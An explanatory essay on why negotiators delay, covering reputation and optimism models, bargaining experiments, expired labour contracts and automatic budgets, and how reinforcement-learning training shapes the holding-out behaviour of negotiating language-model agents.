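The model predicts late deals and no timeouts. A better default for A improves A's terms but doesn't make delay more likely. When waiting shrinks the total to be divided, a better default may make delay less likely, because less is at stake in the last round. Suppose only 80 of the 100 units are left by round ten. If the default gives A 60 and B 10, A would accept 70 in round one and B would accept 20, so they can sign at once. If the default gives A nothing and B 10, A would hold out for 70 and B for 80, so they would wait.

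### Reputations for stubbornness

A party may also refuse to concede so that the other side thinks it never will. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), each side has some chance of being obstinate, meaning it always demands the same share and never accepts less. Flexible parties can imitate obstinate ones. When the two sides' demands add up to more than there is to divide, they enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give in.

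Suppose A and B each demand 60 of the 100 units. Each could have 40 by giving in, so they are fighting over 20. If each round of waiting reduces the value of a deal by 1%, A loses 0.4 units by waiting a round instead of taking 40 now. Waiting is worthwhile for A only if B has at least a 2% chance of giving in that round, since 2% of 20 is 0.4. The same is true for B. In equilibrium, each flexible party gives in at just the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in.

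The longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. If each side starts with a 1% chance of being obstinate, every flexible party will have given in after about 230 rounds. If neither side has given in by then, both are obstinate and they never agree. A flexible party gets only 40 on average, the same as if it had given in at once.

Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as obstinate parties become very rare. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) give one reason in *Reputational Bargaining*. A party with a smaller demand is in a stronger position because its opponent loses more by waiting, so flexible parties have a reason to make moderate demands. In a laboratory version of the game, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, found that people did imitate the obstinate types.

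This model has no deadline, and both sides get nothing if neither ever gives in. But suppose the old terms give A a benefit during the talks, at a rate worth 30 units if they continued forever. A then loses only 0.1 units per round by waiting, instead of 0.4, because giving in would gain it 10 units instead of 40. B now has to give in at a rate of only 0.5% per round to keep A undecided, so B takes much longer than A to establish a reputation for being obstinate. B therefore has to make up for this by giving in at the start with a probability of 97%, so the good default gets A the terms it asked for, usually without delay.

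Fanning and Wolitzky describe a general version with payments during the talks. If both sides are equally patient and obstinacy is very rare, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, with each side's gains measured relative to those payments. The side with the better default again gets better terms.

Adding a deadline brings back late deals. In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016), the parties don't know exactly when the deadline will arrive. Flexible parties imitate obstinate ones, risk missing the deadline, and often agree shortly before it. In the 60/60 example, suppose there is a 5% chance in each round that the talks end with nothing for anyone. A party that waits a round now loses 2.4 units on average instead of 0.4, so each flexible party has to give in at a rate of 12% per round instead of 2%. Deals therefore become more frequent as the deadline becomes more likely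 to arrive.

An outside option can remove the delay altogether. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) studies a buyer whose valuation and outside option are both private. It shows that when obstinacy is very rare and many types of buyer are possible, a flexible buyer either accepts the seller's price immediately or leaves. A buyer with a good default can't leave early, because it has to wait until time runs out to get the default.

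A better alternative doesn't always help the party that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* studies a seller who can break off the talks and sell on the open market. Without that option, a buyer with a low valuation can prove it by responding slowly, and a buyer with a high valuation accepts the seller's offer at once. If the seller might leave, a slow response is weaker evidence of a low valuation. Buyers with high valuations then sometimes delay too, and the seller can end up worse off. The result concerns an outside option, so it doesn't carry over directly to a default.

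### Waiting for a stronger position

Two parties may also wait because each expects to be in a stronger position later. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2016) defines a party's bargaining power as its chance of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Both sides know how much power each has now, but each is optimistic about how much it will have later.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. Each expects to have three quarters of the bargaining power at the deadline, and so to get 75 units then. If a unit at the deadline is worth more than two thirds of a unit today, each would need more than 50 units to settle today, so no split can satisfy both. They wait until the deadline and divide the units according to the bargaining power they turn out to have, which leaves at least one of them with less than the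 75 units they expected.

Simsek and Yildiz show that even very optimistic parties agree immediately if conditions stay the same over time. If they disagreed today, they would disagree every day, and they can't gain from that. A deadline changes the conditions, because whoever has the power when it arrives can keep it long enough to get most of the surplus. Until then, the parties can still hope for a change in who has the power. The delay is longer when they are more optimistic and when the deadline is firmer. With the optimism in this example, delay can waste up to a third of what they have to divide.

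Elections can have the same effect. Simsek and Yildiz give the example of US House Republicans, who were reluctant to negotiate over tax cuts in late 1999, after President Clinton had vetoed their first proposal, because they hoped to win back the presidency. They passed large tax cuts in 2001 under President Bush. The companies in the factory negotiation waited for a similar reason, but they knew the official would be replaced, while the Republicans could have lost the election.

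In Simsek and Yildiz's model, both sides get zero at the deadline, so it doesn't cover a default that favours one of them. Applying their reasoning to the ten-round game suggests that a better default for A would reduce delay, because it shrinks the surplus that both sides are optimistic about. Suppose again that only 80 units are left in round ten and that each side expects to get three quarters of the surplus. With a default of (0, 10), A expects 52.5 from waiting and B expects 62.5. The total of 115 is more than the 100 available today, so they wait. With a default of (60, 10), the surplus is only 10 units. A expects 67.5 and B expects 17.5, for a total of 85, so they can sign today.

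### Why don't the parties bargain the waste away?

If A and B are rational, know each other's payoffs and can divide the 100 units freely, they shouldn't accept a default that leaves both worse off than some deal would. They should find such a deal and share the gain.

It fails when only B knows what its default is worth. A's gamble yields 75 on average, so A will give it up only for a deal worth at least 75. If B's default is worth 30, B can't offer A more than 70. If it is worth 10, B could offer 75 and still gain, but the offer would reveal the low default and A would ask for 90. The gamble wastes 5 units on average, but whichever default B has, it can't use them to persuade A to give up the gamble.

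A and B could have solved the problem before B learned what its default was worth. At that stage, B would expect 20 from A's gamble and A would expect 75, so a binding agreement to split the units 77/23 in every case would make both better off. But once B learns that its default is worth 30, it would rather break the agreement than accept 23. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that earlier economists had found procedures that produce every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. Those procedures have the same weakness, because some people who know their own valuation would expect to do better by not taking part.

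Over-optimistic parties could sometimes avoid waiting by signing a deal that depends on later events. For example, they could agree now that whoever wins the next election will get 75 of the 100 units. This requires an event that both can observe and a contract that the loser can't escape. A party that is only imitating an obstinate one has trouble looking for a compromise, because doing so shows that it is flexible. In Abreu and Gul, if offers are frequent, showing this while the other side may still be obstinate leads to much the same result as giving in.

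As the objection suggests, there is a limit to how much rational parties are likely to waste through private information. Under the best rules in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the trades that fail are worth less than 25 units each. Similarly, A gambles when the default is 60 and the two sides would lose 10 units of joint value if the deal failed. When the default is 0 and they would lose 70, A takes the safe deal.

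## What do people do when the clock or the default favours them?

People often settle a dispute just before a deadline, even when they have had months to do so. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial.

Numbers like these don't show why the parties waited. Some may have hoped the other side would give in, and others may have expected to do better in court. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what each side gets if the talks fail, which makes it easier to tell whether someone is waiting for a better deal or for the default.

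### Deals in the last seconds

In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker had pairs of people bargain by computer over a prize within a fixed time limit. Many pairs agreed in the last few seconds, and some ran out of time and got nothing. Gneezy and colleagues point out that this clustering of agreements near the deadline is far more stable than other results of bargaining experiments. Changing the conditions affects who gets how much, but people still tend to agree late.

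Gneezy and colleagues designed a game to find out whether people delay on purpose, giving one player a clear reason to wait. A proposer and a responder divide 25 tokens, worth 5 cents each. If the responder rejects an offer, the proposer must either offer at least one token more or end the game, which leaves both with nothing.

Without a time limit, a responder who cares only about money should keep refusing. After each refusal, the proposer can still keep something by raising the offer and gets nothing by stopping. This continues until the proposer has offered 24 tokens and keeps one. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and then offer a single token. The responder has no time to ask for more and should accept, because one token is better than none. In theory, the deadline raises the proposer's share from 1 token to 24.

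The 96 participants, most of them students in Boston, each played 25 games with changing partners. Some had no time limit, some had three minutes and some had one minute.

| Time limit | Games | Average accepted offer (of 25 tokens) | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 13.3 | 13% |
| Three minutes | 450 | 11.5 | 20% |
| One minute | 450 | 10.5 | 22% |

The proposers did wait. With a one-minute limit, 87.5% of the agreements came in the last ten seconds. With a three-minute limit, 75.6% came in the last 20 seconds, although 42% of the pairs that agreed without a limit did so within 40 seconds. Responders usually accepted within a few seconds of the final offer, so the proposers caused the delay.

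Waiting got the proposers better terms, but far less than the 24 tokens that theory predicts, and it caused some games to fail. If failed games count as zero, proposers averaged 10.2 tokens per game without a time limit and 11.3 with a one-minute limit, while the responders' average fell from 11.7 to 8.2.

The proposers deliberately delayed to make a better deal. They weren't stalling to reach a default, because a timeout paid both players nothing.

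Another 63 people played versions in which the proposer could give up on the first responder and turn to a second. With a three-minute limit, the average accepted offer fell to 8.5 tokens, and only one of 225 games ended without a deal, compared with a fifth of the games with one responder under the same limit. Three minutes was evidently enough time to agree, so most of the failures with one responder probably came from disagreement over the split.

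### Would the responders have refused more with a better default?

In the games without a time limit, responders rejected an offer of 12 tokens 166 times, and the proposer ended the game in only four of those cases. A responder who refused 12 and then accepted 13 could therefore expect 12.7 tokens, so refusing made sense.

Refusing 13 was much riskier. Responders refused it 128 times, and the proposer ended the game in 25 of those cases. A responder hoping for 14 had about an 80% chance of getting it, so could expect only 11.3 tokens on average.

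In terms of the hold-out inequality, the safe deal s is 13, the high demand h is 14, the chance of success q is 0.805 and the default d is 0. If the default had instead given the responder 10 tokens, refusing would have earned an average of 0.805 × 14 + 0.195 × 10, or 13.2, which is slightly more than 13. The two choices are equal on average when the default is just under 9 tokens. With a higher default, the same people would have been right to refuse the safe deal, which they should have accepted in the actual game.

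This calculation assumes that proposers would have ended the game just as often. They might not have, since ending it would no longer have punished the responder much. But it shows how a moderate default can make holding out worthwhile even for just one more token.

### Time pressure and hidden deadlines

A deadline can also push people toward agreement. Stuhlmacher and colleagues combined the results of many experiments in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998) and found that negotiators under high time pressure were more likely to concede, cooperate and reach a deal. Time pressure changed how they negotiated more when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple, and less when the opponent was tough and inflexible.

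Karagözoğlu and Kocher found the opposite effect on agreement in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*. They gave some pairs 90 seconds and others ten minutes. First proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar in both groups, but the pairs with 90 seconds reached agreement less often, especially if their first proposals were far apart. They were also less likely to split the money equally.

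The results may differ because Stuhlmacher and colleagues combined several kinds of time pressure. If each hour of talks costs money, a negotiator has a reason to settle early. But a 90-second limit gives people less chance to find a deal, even if they want one.

Karagözoğlu and Kocher's data also show how easy it is to misread a deadline effect. Among the pairs that agreed, those with 90 seconds were more likely to agree at the last moment than those with more time. That difference disappears once failed negotiations are included, so pairs with little time didn't make last-moment deals more often overall.

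We can't infer much from this about a party with a good default. A's default is worth 60, so A doesn't risk losing everything if the talks end without a deal. The same clock puts much more pressure on B, whose default is worth 10.

A deadline also has a different effect when only one side knows about it. Moore (2004) argues in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* that negotiators who hide a final deadline hurt themselves. If a buyer has to leave for the airport at six, the talks end at six for the seller too. A seller who doesn't know this may plan to make concessions at seven, and both lose the deal. This is the same accident as when B planned to concede in round eleven, although it looks like a timeout caused by stubbornness.

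A later experiment tested whether this advice holds for negotiators in a weak position. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* varied the time pressure, whether the other side knew about it, and the quality of each side's BATNA. Negotiators did better by revealing their deadline, however good or bad their BATNA was.

That result appears to come from an experiment that Francesca Gino and Don Moore published in 2008. Moore has since noted that Gino collected and analysed the data, and Harvard has concluded that she committed research misconduct in other studies, which she denies. It is safer not to rely on the result until someone else repeats the experiment.

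### How much does a better default improve the deal?

Nash's formula predicts that A's share rises by 5 units when its default improves by 10. To test this, experimenters have to vary what the parties get if they fail to agree.

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested how outside options affect bargaining in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). Under the outside option principle, an outside option improves a player's terms only if it is worth more than the deal the player would get without it. This principle predicted people's behaviour better than the idea that even a small outside option improves a player's terms.

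Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, varied the default itself. Their 176 participants, mostly students at the University of Aberdeen, bargained in pairs over £10. Before each negotiation, they spent five minutes using a key to convert words into numbers, letter by letter. Each finished word added 15p to a player's default payoff. One player in each pair had shorter words, and so usually finished more of them and started with the better default. Both players then saw both defaults.

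Half the participants wrote down a single demand at the same time as the other player. If the two demands added up to £10 or less, both players got what they asked for. Otherwise, they got their defaults. The other half had two minutes to exchange proposals freely, but could send no other messages.

In free bargaining, the defaults averaged 43% of the money for the better-placed player and 26% for the other. That left a surplus of 31%, almost the same as A and B have in the (60, 10) game. Nash's solution for these averages gives the better-placed player about 59% of the money. In the deals people made, that player got 56%.

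To measure the response more exactly, suppose that 10 of the 100 units move from B's default to A's. Both changes help A, so theory predicts that A's share will rise by 10. Anbarci and Feltovich's estimates for completed deals imply these increases instead:

| How they bargained | A's default is below half of the total | A's default is above half of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One demand each | 2.5 | 7.2 |
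| Two minutes of free proposals | 6.8 | 8.7 |

People therefore respond less than they should in most conditions, but they come close when they can exchange proposals and an even split would leave A worse off than the default. The estimated response in that case is 8.7, with a margin of error from 7.2 to 10.2, so the true response could be the full 10 or well short of it.

### The pull of an even split

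The difference between the two columns comes mostly from the appeal of equal splits. When neither default was above half, equal splits made up 54% of the deals with single demands and 42% of those with free bargaining. When one player's default was above half, those shares fell to 5% and 8%.

An even split is attractive partly because it is easy to guess. Two people who have to write down demands without talking can both ask for half and be fairly sure their demands will be compatible. This predictability matters less when they can exchange proposals, which would explain why people responded more to their defaults in free bargaining.

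People may also think an equal split is fair. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues in which proposers could demand either 85% of the money or a single smaller share. They chose 85% much less often when the smaller share was exactly 50% than when it was 45% or 55%. A preference for roughly equal payoffs wouldn't explain such a sharp change.

Risk aversion doesn't explain the weak response to defaults either. Anbarci and Feltovich show that under the usual models of risk aversion, A's share should rise by 10 units or more in the example above, but in the experiments it rises by less.

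Some people accept an equal split even when it leaves them with less than their default. In a 1982 experiment, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer gave one player a default worth about 80% of the total and the other little or nothing. Many pairs still split the money equally, but they bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of the deal, so the favoured player may have been embarrassed to insist on more. In 1985, Hoffman and Spitzer let players earn the favoured position in a game and told them they were entitled to use it. The favoured players still averaged less than their default.

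Anonymous experiments find a more moderate shortfall. In 1993, Lawrence Kahn and Keith Murnighan tested 32 versions of an alternating-offers game, varying patience, the risk of breakdown and outside options. People responded 48% to 88% as much as theory predicts, depending on the measure. In a 2007 experiment with eleven different defaults, Fischer and colleagues found about three quarters of the predicted response. An earlier experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich randomly assigned defaults of between 5% and 45% of the total. It found about 40% of the predicted response when players made single demands and 60% when they bargained freely.

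Making people earn their defaults seems to make only a small difference. In a direct comparison, Feltovich found that earning them increased the response by a small but significant amount.

For A, with its default of 60, this evidence is fairly encouraging. A would have good reason to stall if people in B's position kept offering 50, but equal splits become rare when everyone can see that A will get 60 without a deal. Stalling also isn't worthwhile if people respond slightly too little to a change in the default. If A's default rises from 60 to 70, Nash's solution raises its share from 75 to 80. If people respond only 87% as much, A's share rises to a little over 79, so A still gains about 9 units by signing.

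### Do better defaults lead to more failures?

In Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment, the two defaults always added up to less than the full £10, so some deal would have left both players better off. Even so, 38% of the pairs with single demands and 20% of those with free bargaining ended up with their defaults.

The failure rate was high with single demands because each player had to guess what the other would ask for. The failures in free bargaining are harder to explain. A last-minute rush probably wasn't the main cause, because about two thirds of the people in failed negotiations made no proposal in the last 30 seconds.

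A similar share of negotiations fails when nobody has a good default. In the deadline games of Gneezy and colleagues, where failure paid nothing, 20% to 22% of negotiations failed. The registered plan for *Bargaining and Deadlines*, an experiment with 384 participants, mentions an earlier study in which about 25% failed even though a deal was worthwhile. These experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that about one in five negotiations normally fails when people bargain over small sums, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that someone wanted the default.

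The 20% failure rate is an average over good and bad defaults, so it doesn't show whether better defaults cause more failures. Testing that would require comparing failure rates under good and bad defaults within the same game. Even if better defaults led to more failures, the reason might be that people try less hard to save a deal when the surplus is smaller.

The rules of this experiment also gave people little reason to stall. In free bargaining, either player could end the talks at any time by clicking a button, which gave both players their defaults immediately. A player who preferred the default could take it in the first second, instead of waiting for time to run out as A must.

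### Working under an expired contract

Outside the laboratory, a US union whose contract has expired can keep working under the old terms instead of striking. In *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (1992), Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy call this a holdout, which is different from holding out in the sense of refusing an acceptable offer.

Who gains from the delay depends on whether the old wage is above or below what a new contract would set. Suppose the old wage is $20 an hour and a new contract would raise it to $21. The employer saves $40 a week on each full-time worker for as long as the talks last. If business is bad and a new contract would cut the wage to $19, each full-time worker gains $40 a week from the delay.

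Cramton and Tracy studied large private-sector contracts in the United States from 1970 to 1989. Holdouts were much more common than strikes, although economists had mostly written about strikes. Unions were more likely to strike when inflation had eroded the old wage and when unemployment was low. This fits the idea that unions pay attention to the default, since working under a poor old wage puts little pressure on the employer. When unemployment is low, strikers lose less income because they can more easily find temporary work.

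Cramton and Tracy explain the delay by private information, so it doesn't mean that either side was stalling. The union doesn't know how much the employer can afford, and an employer that can't pay much shows this by putting up with a long dispute. Both sides want a new contract but need time to find out which one. Whether the union strikes or keeps working in the meantime depends on the default.

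Back pay can also remove the reason to wait. If the parties agree on $21 after ten weeks and apply it from the day the old contract expired, the employer has to pay each worker the $400 it saved. It gains only the use of the money in the meantime. An employer that stalls to save on wages should therefore strongly resist back pay. A slow employer that offers back pay from the beginning probably has some other reason for the delay.

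The old terms can also be replaced. In the private sector, US employers generally have to keep most of the old terms while they bargain, but they may impose their final offer once talks reach a genuine impasse. That offer may be much better for the employer than the old contract, which gives it a reason to steer the talks toward failure by making proposals the union is sure to refuse. US law requires both sides to bargain in good faith, so an employer can't lawfully pretend to bargain just to reach an impasse. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a proposal is hopeless or just tough.

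### New York's Triborough Amendment

For public employees in New York, the old terms are a much firmer default. The state's Taylor Law of 1967 bans them from striking. In 1982 the legislature added the Triborough Amendment, which requires public employers to keep all the terms of an expired contract in force until the parties sign a new one. A union that strikes loses this protection.

The terms that continue include raises for each additional year of service, called steps. Say a teacher earns $70,000 and the old contract provides a 2% step. The teacher gets $71,400 the next year, even if the union and the school district have agreed on nothing. But general raises have to wait for a new contract.

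The amendment can favour either side. If a school district wants teachers to pay more for their health insurance, the union can refuse and keep the old insurance terms. If the union wants a general raise, the district saves money by waiting. Critics concentrate on the first case and argue that the amendment leaves unions little reason to make concessions. Supporters answer that workers who can't strike need protection against an employer that could otherwise cut their pay as soon as a contract ran out.

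Delay has followed in some cases. When Bill de Blasio became mayor of New York City in January 2014, every city employees' union was working under an expired contract. The teachers' contract had run out in 2009, and their union settled in May 2014, with retroactive raises for the years since.

The amendment made this wait bearable for the unions but may not have caused it. The previous mayor, Michael Bloomberg, had resisted paying raises for past years, and the recession had hurt the city's finances. The unions also knew that Bloomberg would leave office at the end of 2013 and could hope for better terms from the next mayor, much as the companies in the factory negotiation hoped for better terms from the next official.

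On that reading, the unions delayed on purpose because they were waiting for a different negotiator, and the old contract was tolerable in the meantime. If they had preferred the old terms to any available deal, they would have had no reason to sign in 2014 either.

Following the same unions over time would test the 1982 amendment better than comparing New York before and after it, because a 1972 ruling had already required public employers to keep many of the old terms during talks. If the amendment causes stalling, unions should take longest to settle when employers want concessions and market terms have become worse than the old contract. They should settle faster when inflation has made the old terms unattractive.

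The amendment also doesn't set the final default for everyone. Police and firefighters in New York can take a deadlock to arbitration, so both the award they expect and the contract they already have matter to them.

### Budgets that renew themselves

A continuing resolution is a temporary law that keeps the US government running, usually at about the previous year's funding, when Congress hasn't agreed on a new budget. Congress normally has to pass each one. If it doesn't, the parts of the government without funding shut down.

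A government shutdown is a default that most people dislike, so the pressure to settle can be strong. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School quotes a *New Yorker* article on three long shutdowns before the one in 2025. In each, the side that had forced the issue gave in under public pressure without getting what it wanted.

An automatic continuing resolution would remove this pressure, because the old funding would continue without a vote. Members of Congress have proposed this for decades, and in 1997 President Clinton vetoed a bill that included it. He objected that it would fund the government below the level the two parties had just set in their budget agreement.

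That objection shows who gains from delay. Suppose last year's spending was 100, one party wants 100 and the other wants 110. Both have a reason to compromise at 105 if failure means a shutdown, but if it means another year at 100, the first party already has what it wants and can let the talks run out. With 3% inflation, the same 100 buys only what about 97 did last year, so a party that wants cuts gets some of them just by waiting, while a party that wants a new programme gets nothing.

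Some US states have rules of this kind. In Wisconsin, existing funding continues if the legislature has not passed a new budget by 1 July, when the budget year starts. In 2007 the governor did not sign the budget until late October, almost four months late.

In 2019 North Carolina's governor, Roy Cooper, a Democrat, vetoed the two-year budget passed by the Republican legislature, mainly because it didn't expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The legislature didn't override the veto, and the state never passed a full budget for those two years. It ran on the old funding and a series of smaller spending bills.

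The automatic default made this possible, since a shutdown would have forced both sides to resume negotiating. But either side may have preferred the old budget to a compromise, and perhaps both did. Schweinsberg and colleagues would call the failure forced if only one side preferred it, and wanted if both did. The smaller bills make it even harder to say who was stalling, because the two sides used them to agree on the parts of the budget that mattered most to both.

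Budgets are also often late for more ordinary reasons. Asger Lau Andersen, David Dreyer Lassen and Lasse Holbøll Westh Nielsen found that almost a quarter of US state budgets from 1988 to 2007 were late (*Late Budgets*, 2012). Delays were more common when different parties controlled the legislature and the governor's office, and when the state's finances had changed, particularly for the worse. When a state with an automatic default passes its budget late, the cause may therefore just be divided government and worsening finances.

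### Which of these people were stalling?

The clearest human case is the factory negotiation, where only one side's reason to wait changed. In the deadline games, proposers also delayed on purpose, but they wanted a deal and usually got one. In Anbarci and Feltovich's study, a better default improved the terms of a deal, but players could end the talks at once by pressing a button, so they had no need to stall.

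The labour and budget cases have the right kind of default, and a party can profit from each month of delay. However, they don't offer a comparison in which only the default changes. A strike wave after inflation comes closest, because the old wage has lost value while the rules have stayed the same, but the fall in real wages also changes what workers ask for.

New York's teachers and North Carolina's politicians may also have been waiting for elections that could change who was negotiating. When talks have a fixed end and the negotiators are not expected to change, there are fewer innocent explanations for a party's repeated refusal of good offers. Few negotiations outside the laboratory meet these conditions, but experimenters can easily create them for software agents.

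## What do negotiators trained by reinforcement learning learn?

The no-deal reward affects how much risk a negotiating agent learns to take. Three studies from 2026 used reinforcement learning to train language models to haggle. In two, most of the models learned to get better terms, and one also learned to leave when no good deal was possible. In the third, the models' share of each deal stayed about the same after training. None of the studies gave its agent a good default, so they can't show whether training would teach an agent to stall.

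### How a final reward reaches an early refusal

A negotiating agent usually gets its reward only when the talks end. Refusing an offer in round two brings no immediate reward, so the training algorithm has to estimate from the final reward whether the refusal was a good move.

A negotiator trained by reinforcement learning can learn to estimate what each situation is worth. If it refuses an offer in the last round, it gets the no-deal reward. A refusal one round earlier is worth the average of the outcomes that can follow, including no deal, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. These estimates follow Bellman's principle of optimality, which Garrido-Merchán equates with subgame perfection in game theory. But the agent learns them from experience, so they can be badly wrong for situations it rarely meets.

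The 2026 studies all used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which skips these estimates. The agent plays the same case eight times, and training compares each final reward with the group's average. Every move in a negotiation becomes more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below. An early refusal therefore becomes more or less likely depending on the final reward, whether or not it affected that reward.

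Suppose the agent can take a safe deal worth 0.5 or refuse it and demand 0.8, which its opponent accepts half the time. In a group of eight, the agent takes the safe deal four times and demands 0.8 four times, succeeding twice. The last three columns show how far each result is above or below the group's average.

| No-deal reward | Average from holding out | Safe deal | Successful demand | Failure |
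|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.25 | +0.125 | +0.425 | −0.675 |
| 0 | 0.40 | +0.05 | +0.35 | −0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | −0.05 | +0.25 | −0.15 |

By the hold-out inequality, the agent should hold out if the no-deal reward is above 0.2, and training pushes it in the same direction. When the no-deal reward is −0.3 or 0, the two failures outweigh the two successes, so holding out becomes less likely. When it is 0.4, the successes outweigh the failures and holding out becomes more likely, even though each failure is still below average. The agent is then holding out for 0.8 rather than stalling, because 0.4 is the worst of the three results.

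Training would produce real stalling if the opponent never accepted 0.8 and the default were worth more than 0.5, the value of the safe deal. Every refusal would then end in the default, which would be the better outcome for the negotiator.

Only the differences between the results matter, so adding 0.3 to all of them would leave the last three columns unchanged. Whether a no-deal reward of zero is neutral therefore depends on what the available deals are worth.

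### Why an agent needs a clock to learn timing

A policy can't treat two situations differently if the agent has the same information in both, so an agent can't hold out until the last round and then give in unless its information includes which round is the last.

In a hypothetical two-round negotiation, an agent demands either 0.8 or 0.5 in each round. Half of its opponents accept either demand, and the other half accept only 0.5. An agent that knows which round it is in should demand 0.8 in round one and 0.5 in round two. It averages 0.65 and always gets a deal.

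An agent that can't tell the rounds apart has to use the same mix of demands in both. If failure is worth 0, it does best by demanding 0.8 about 30% of the time, which gets it 0.52 on average. If failure is worth 0.4, it does best by demanding 0.8 every time, which gets it 0.60 on average and causes half of the negotiations to time out. An agent that can tell the rounds apart would still get 0.65 without any timeouts, so the better default leads to failures here only because the agent doesn't know which round it is in.

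An agent that prefers the default to every available deal can get it by refusing every deal, without keeping track of time. Poor timing is therefore a sign that an agent can't see the deadline, but it doesn't rule out stalling.

A language model can "see the clock" to some extent even if nobody tells it the round limit. If it can see the whole conversation, it can count the rounds so far. If the limit is always the same in training, the model may also learn to settle shortly before it.

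In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Kris Cao and colleagues had agents divide a few items between them, and varied the number of turns at random from one negotiation to the next. If the number were fixed, the agent with the last turn could wait and then make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The random limit means neither agent can count on having the last turn. It also makes it harder to stall deliberately until the turns run out, since an agent can't tell how long it has to wait.

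### Agents that bargained with numbers

Long before language models could haggle, researchers built negotiating programs that exchanged only numbers. Many of them followed a time-based concession rule, in which a demand depends on how much time has passed and not on what the other side does. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a common version:

demand at time t = lowest + (highest − lowest) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/c))

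T is the deadline and c sets how quickly the program concedes. Suppose B uses this rule in the ten-round game, with 90 as its highest demand and 10 as its lowest. With c = 1, its demand falls by 8 units every round. With c = 5, its demand is down to about 20 by round five. With c = 0.2, B asks for 87.5 in round five and 43 in round nine, then drops to 10 in round ten. Negotiation researchers call an agent that concedes this late a "Boulware" agent, after a General Electric executive known for firm offers.

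A learning agent can exploit such a program by waiting, because the best terms always come in the last round. But if it waits one round too long, it gets nothing. Chang compares this to cliff-walking, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning in which the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff.

The default determines how much the agent loses if the negotiation fails. Against the program that concedes 8 units per round, A can get 82 units in round nine or 90 in round ten. An agent in training still makes random moves, so suppose it fails to accept in round ten 10% of the time. If A gets nothing after a failure, waiting for round ten yields 81 units on average, and the agent should take the 82. If A gets 60 after a failure, waiting yields 87. A better default therefore makes it worthwhile to wait longer and risk failure, even though the agent still prefers a deal to the default.

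Chang trained two neural networks, one to make offers and one to decide when to accept. Against time-based opponents, they learned to exploit their opponents' concession rule, reaching up to 90% efficiency in their offers and up to 80% in their acceptances. Against opponents that responded to their behaviour, they learned to cooperate, sometimes by making threats that a rational player wouldn't carry out. The agents scored zero if they missed the deadline, so they had nothing to gain from a timeout.

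Tamara Florijn, Pınar Yolum and Tim Baarslag studied a better default directly in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (2024). Their algorithm finds the best sequence of offers for an agent with a reservation value and beliefs about what its opponent will accept. An agent with a high reservation value can take more risk in its offers, as the hold-out inequality suggests. The algorithm calculates these offers instead of learning them, so it shows what a well-informed agent should do rather than what training would produce.

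### A buyer that went through a deadlock

The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* is a language model with about 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It haggled over products from Amazon with a seller built on the same model. Software checked the seller's moves to stop it from selling below cost. Neither side knew the other's price limit, but both knew from their instructions that they had six turns.

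If the two agreed on a price, the buyer's reward was

(budget − price) / |budget − cost|.

For one bottle of cologne, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. Paying $30 earned the buyer a reward of 0.79, and paying the full $56 earned 0. Quitting or running out of turns also earned 0. If the buyer proposed a price above its budget or broke the format rules, the negotiation ended and the buyer received −1.

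No deal was therefore worth exactly as much as the worst deal the buyer could afford, and any better deal paid more.

Before training, the buyer opened at $50 for the cologne and then paid its whole $56. After 60 training iterations of 512 negotiations each, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and bought the bottle for $30.

In the first 12 iterations, the buyer's opening offers fell sharply. From iteration 12 to 20 they were so low that the seller often walked away. The share of negotiations ending in a deal fell to its lowest point, and the negotiations grew longer. After that, the buyer raised its opening offers a little and deals recovered. From iteration 30 it lowered its offers again, but this time it kept the seller talking, and about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

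On products it hadn't seen in training, the final buyer reached a deal 92% of the time and captured 84% of the available surplus in those deals. The untrained model had reached a deal 73% of the time and captured 24%. GPT-5.4, which is much stronger at general tasks, also reached a deal 92% of the time but captured only 44%.

### Why the deadlock isn't a preference for the default

During iterations 12 to 20, the buyer kept making offers the seller refused, and many negotiations went on for longer without a deal. The buyer is unlikely to have learned to prefer failure, though these iterations alone might suggest it, because failure earned no reward and almost any deal within the budget earned some.

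A simpler explanation is that low offers had worked until then, so training kept lowering them. Suppose the buyer reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and captures 40% of the surplus in each, for an average reward of 0.36. If lower offers raise its share to 60% but reduce the rate of agreement to 60%, the average is still 0.36. The reward can stay flat while agreements fall sharply, as it did during the deadlock.

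The buyer also took the very favourable deals it could get in this phase, which is hard to explain if it had learned to make negotiations fail. The deadlock disappeared with more training. If failure had earned the buyer more than deals did, more training should have made failures more common.

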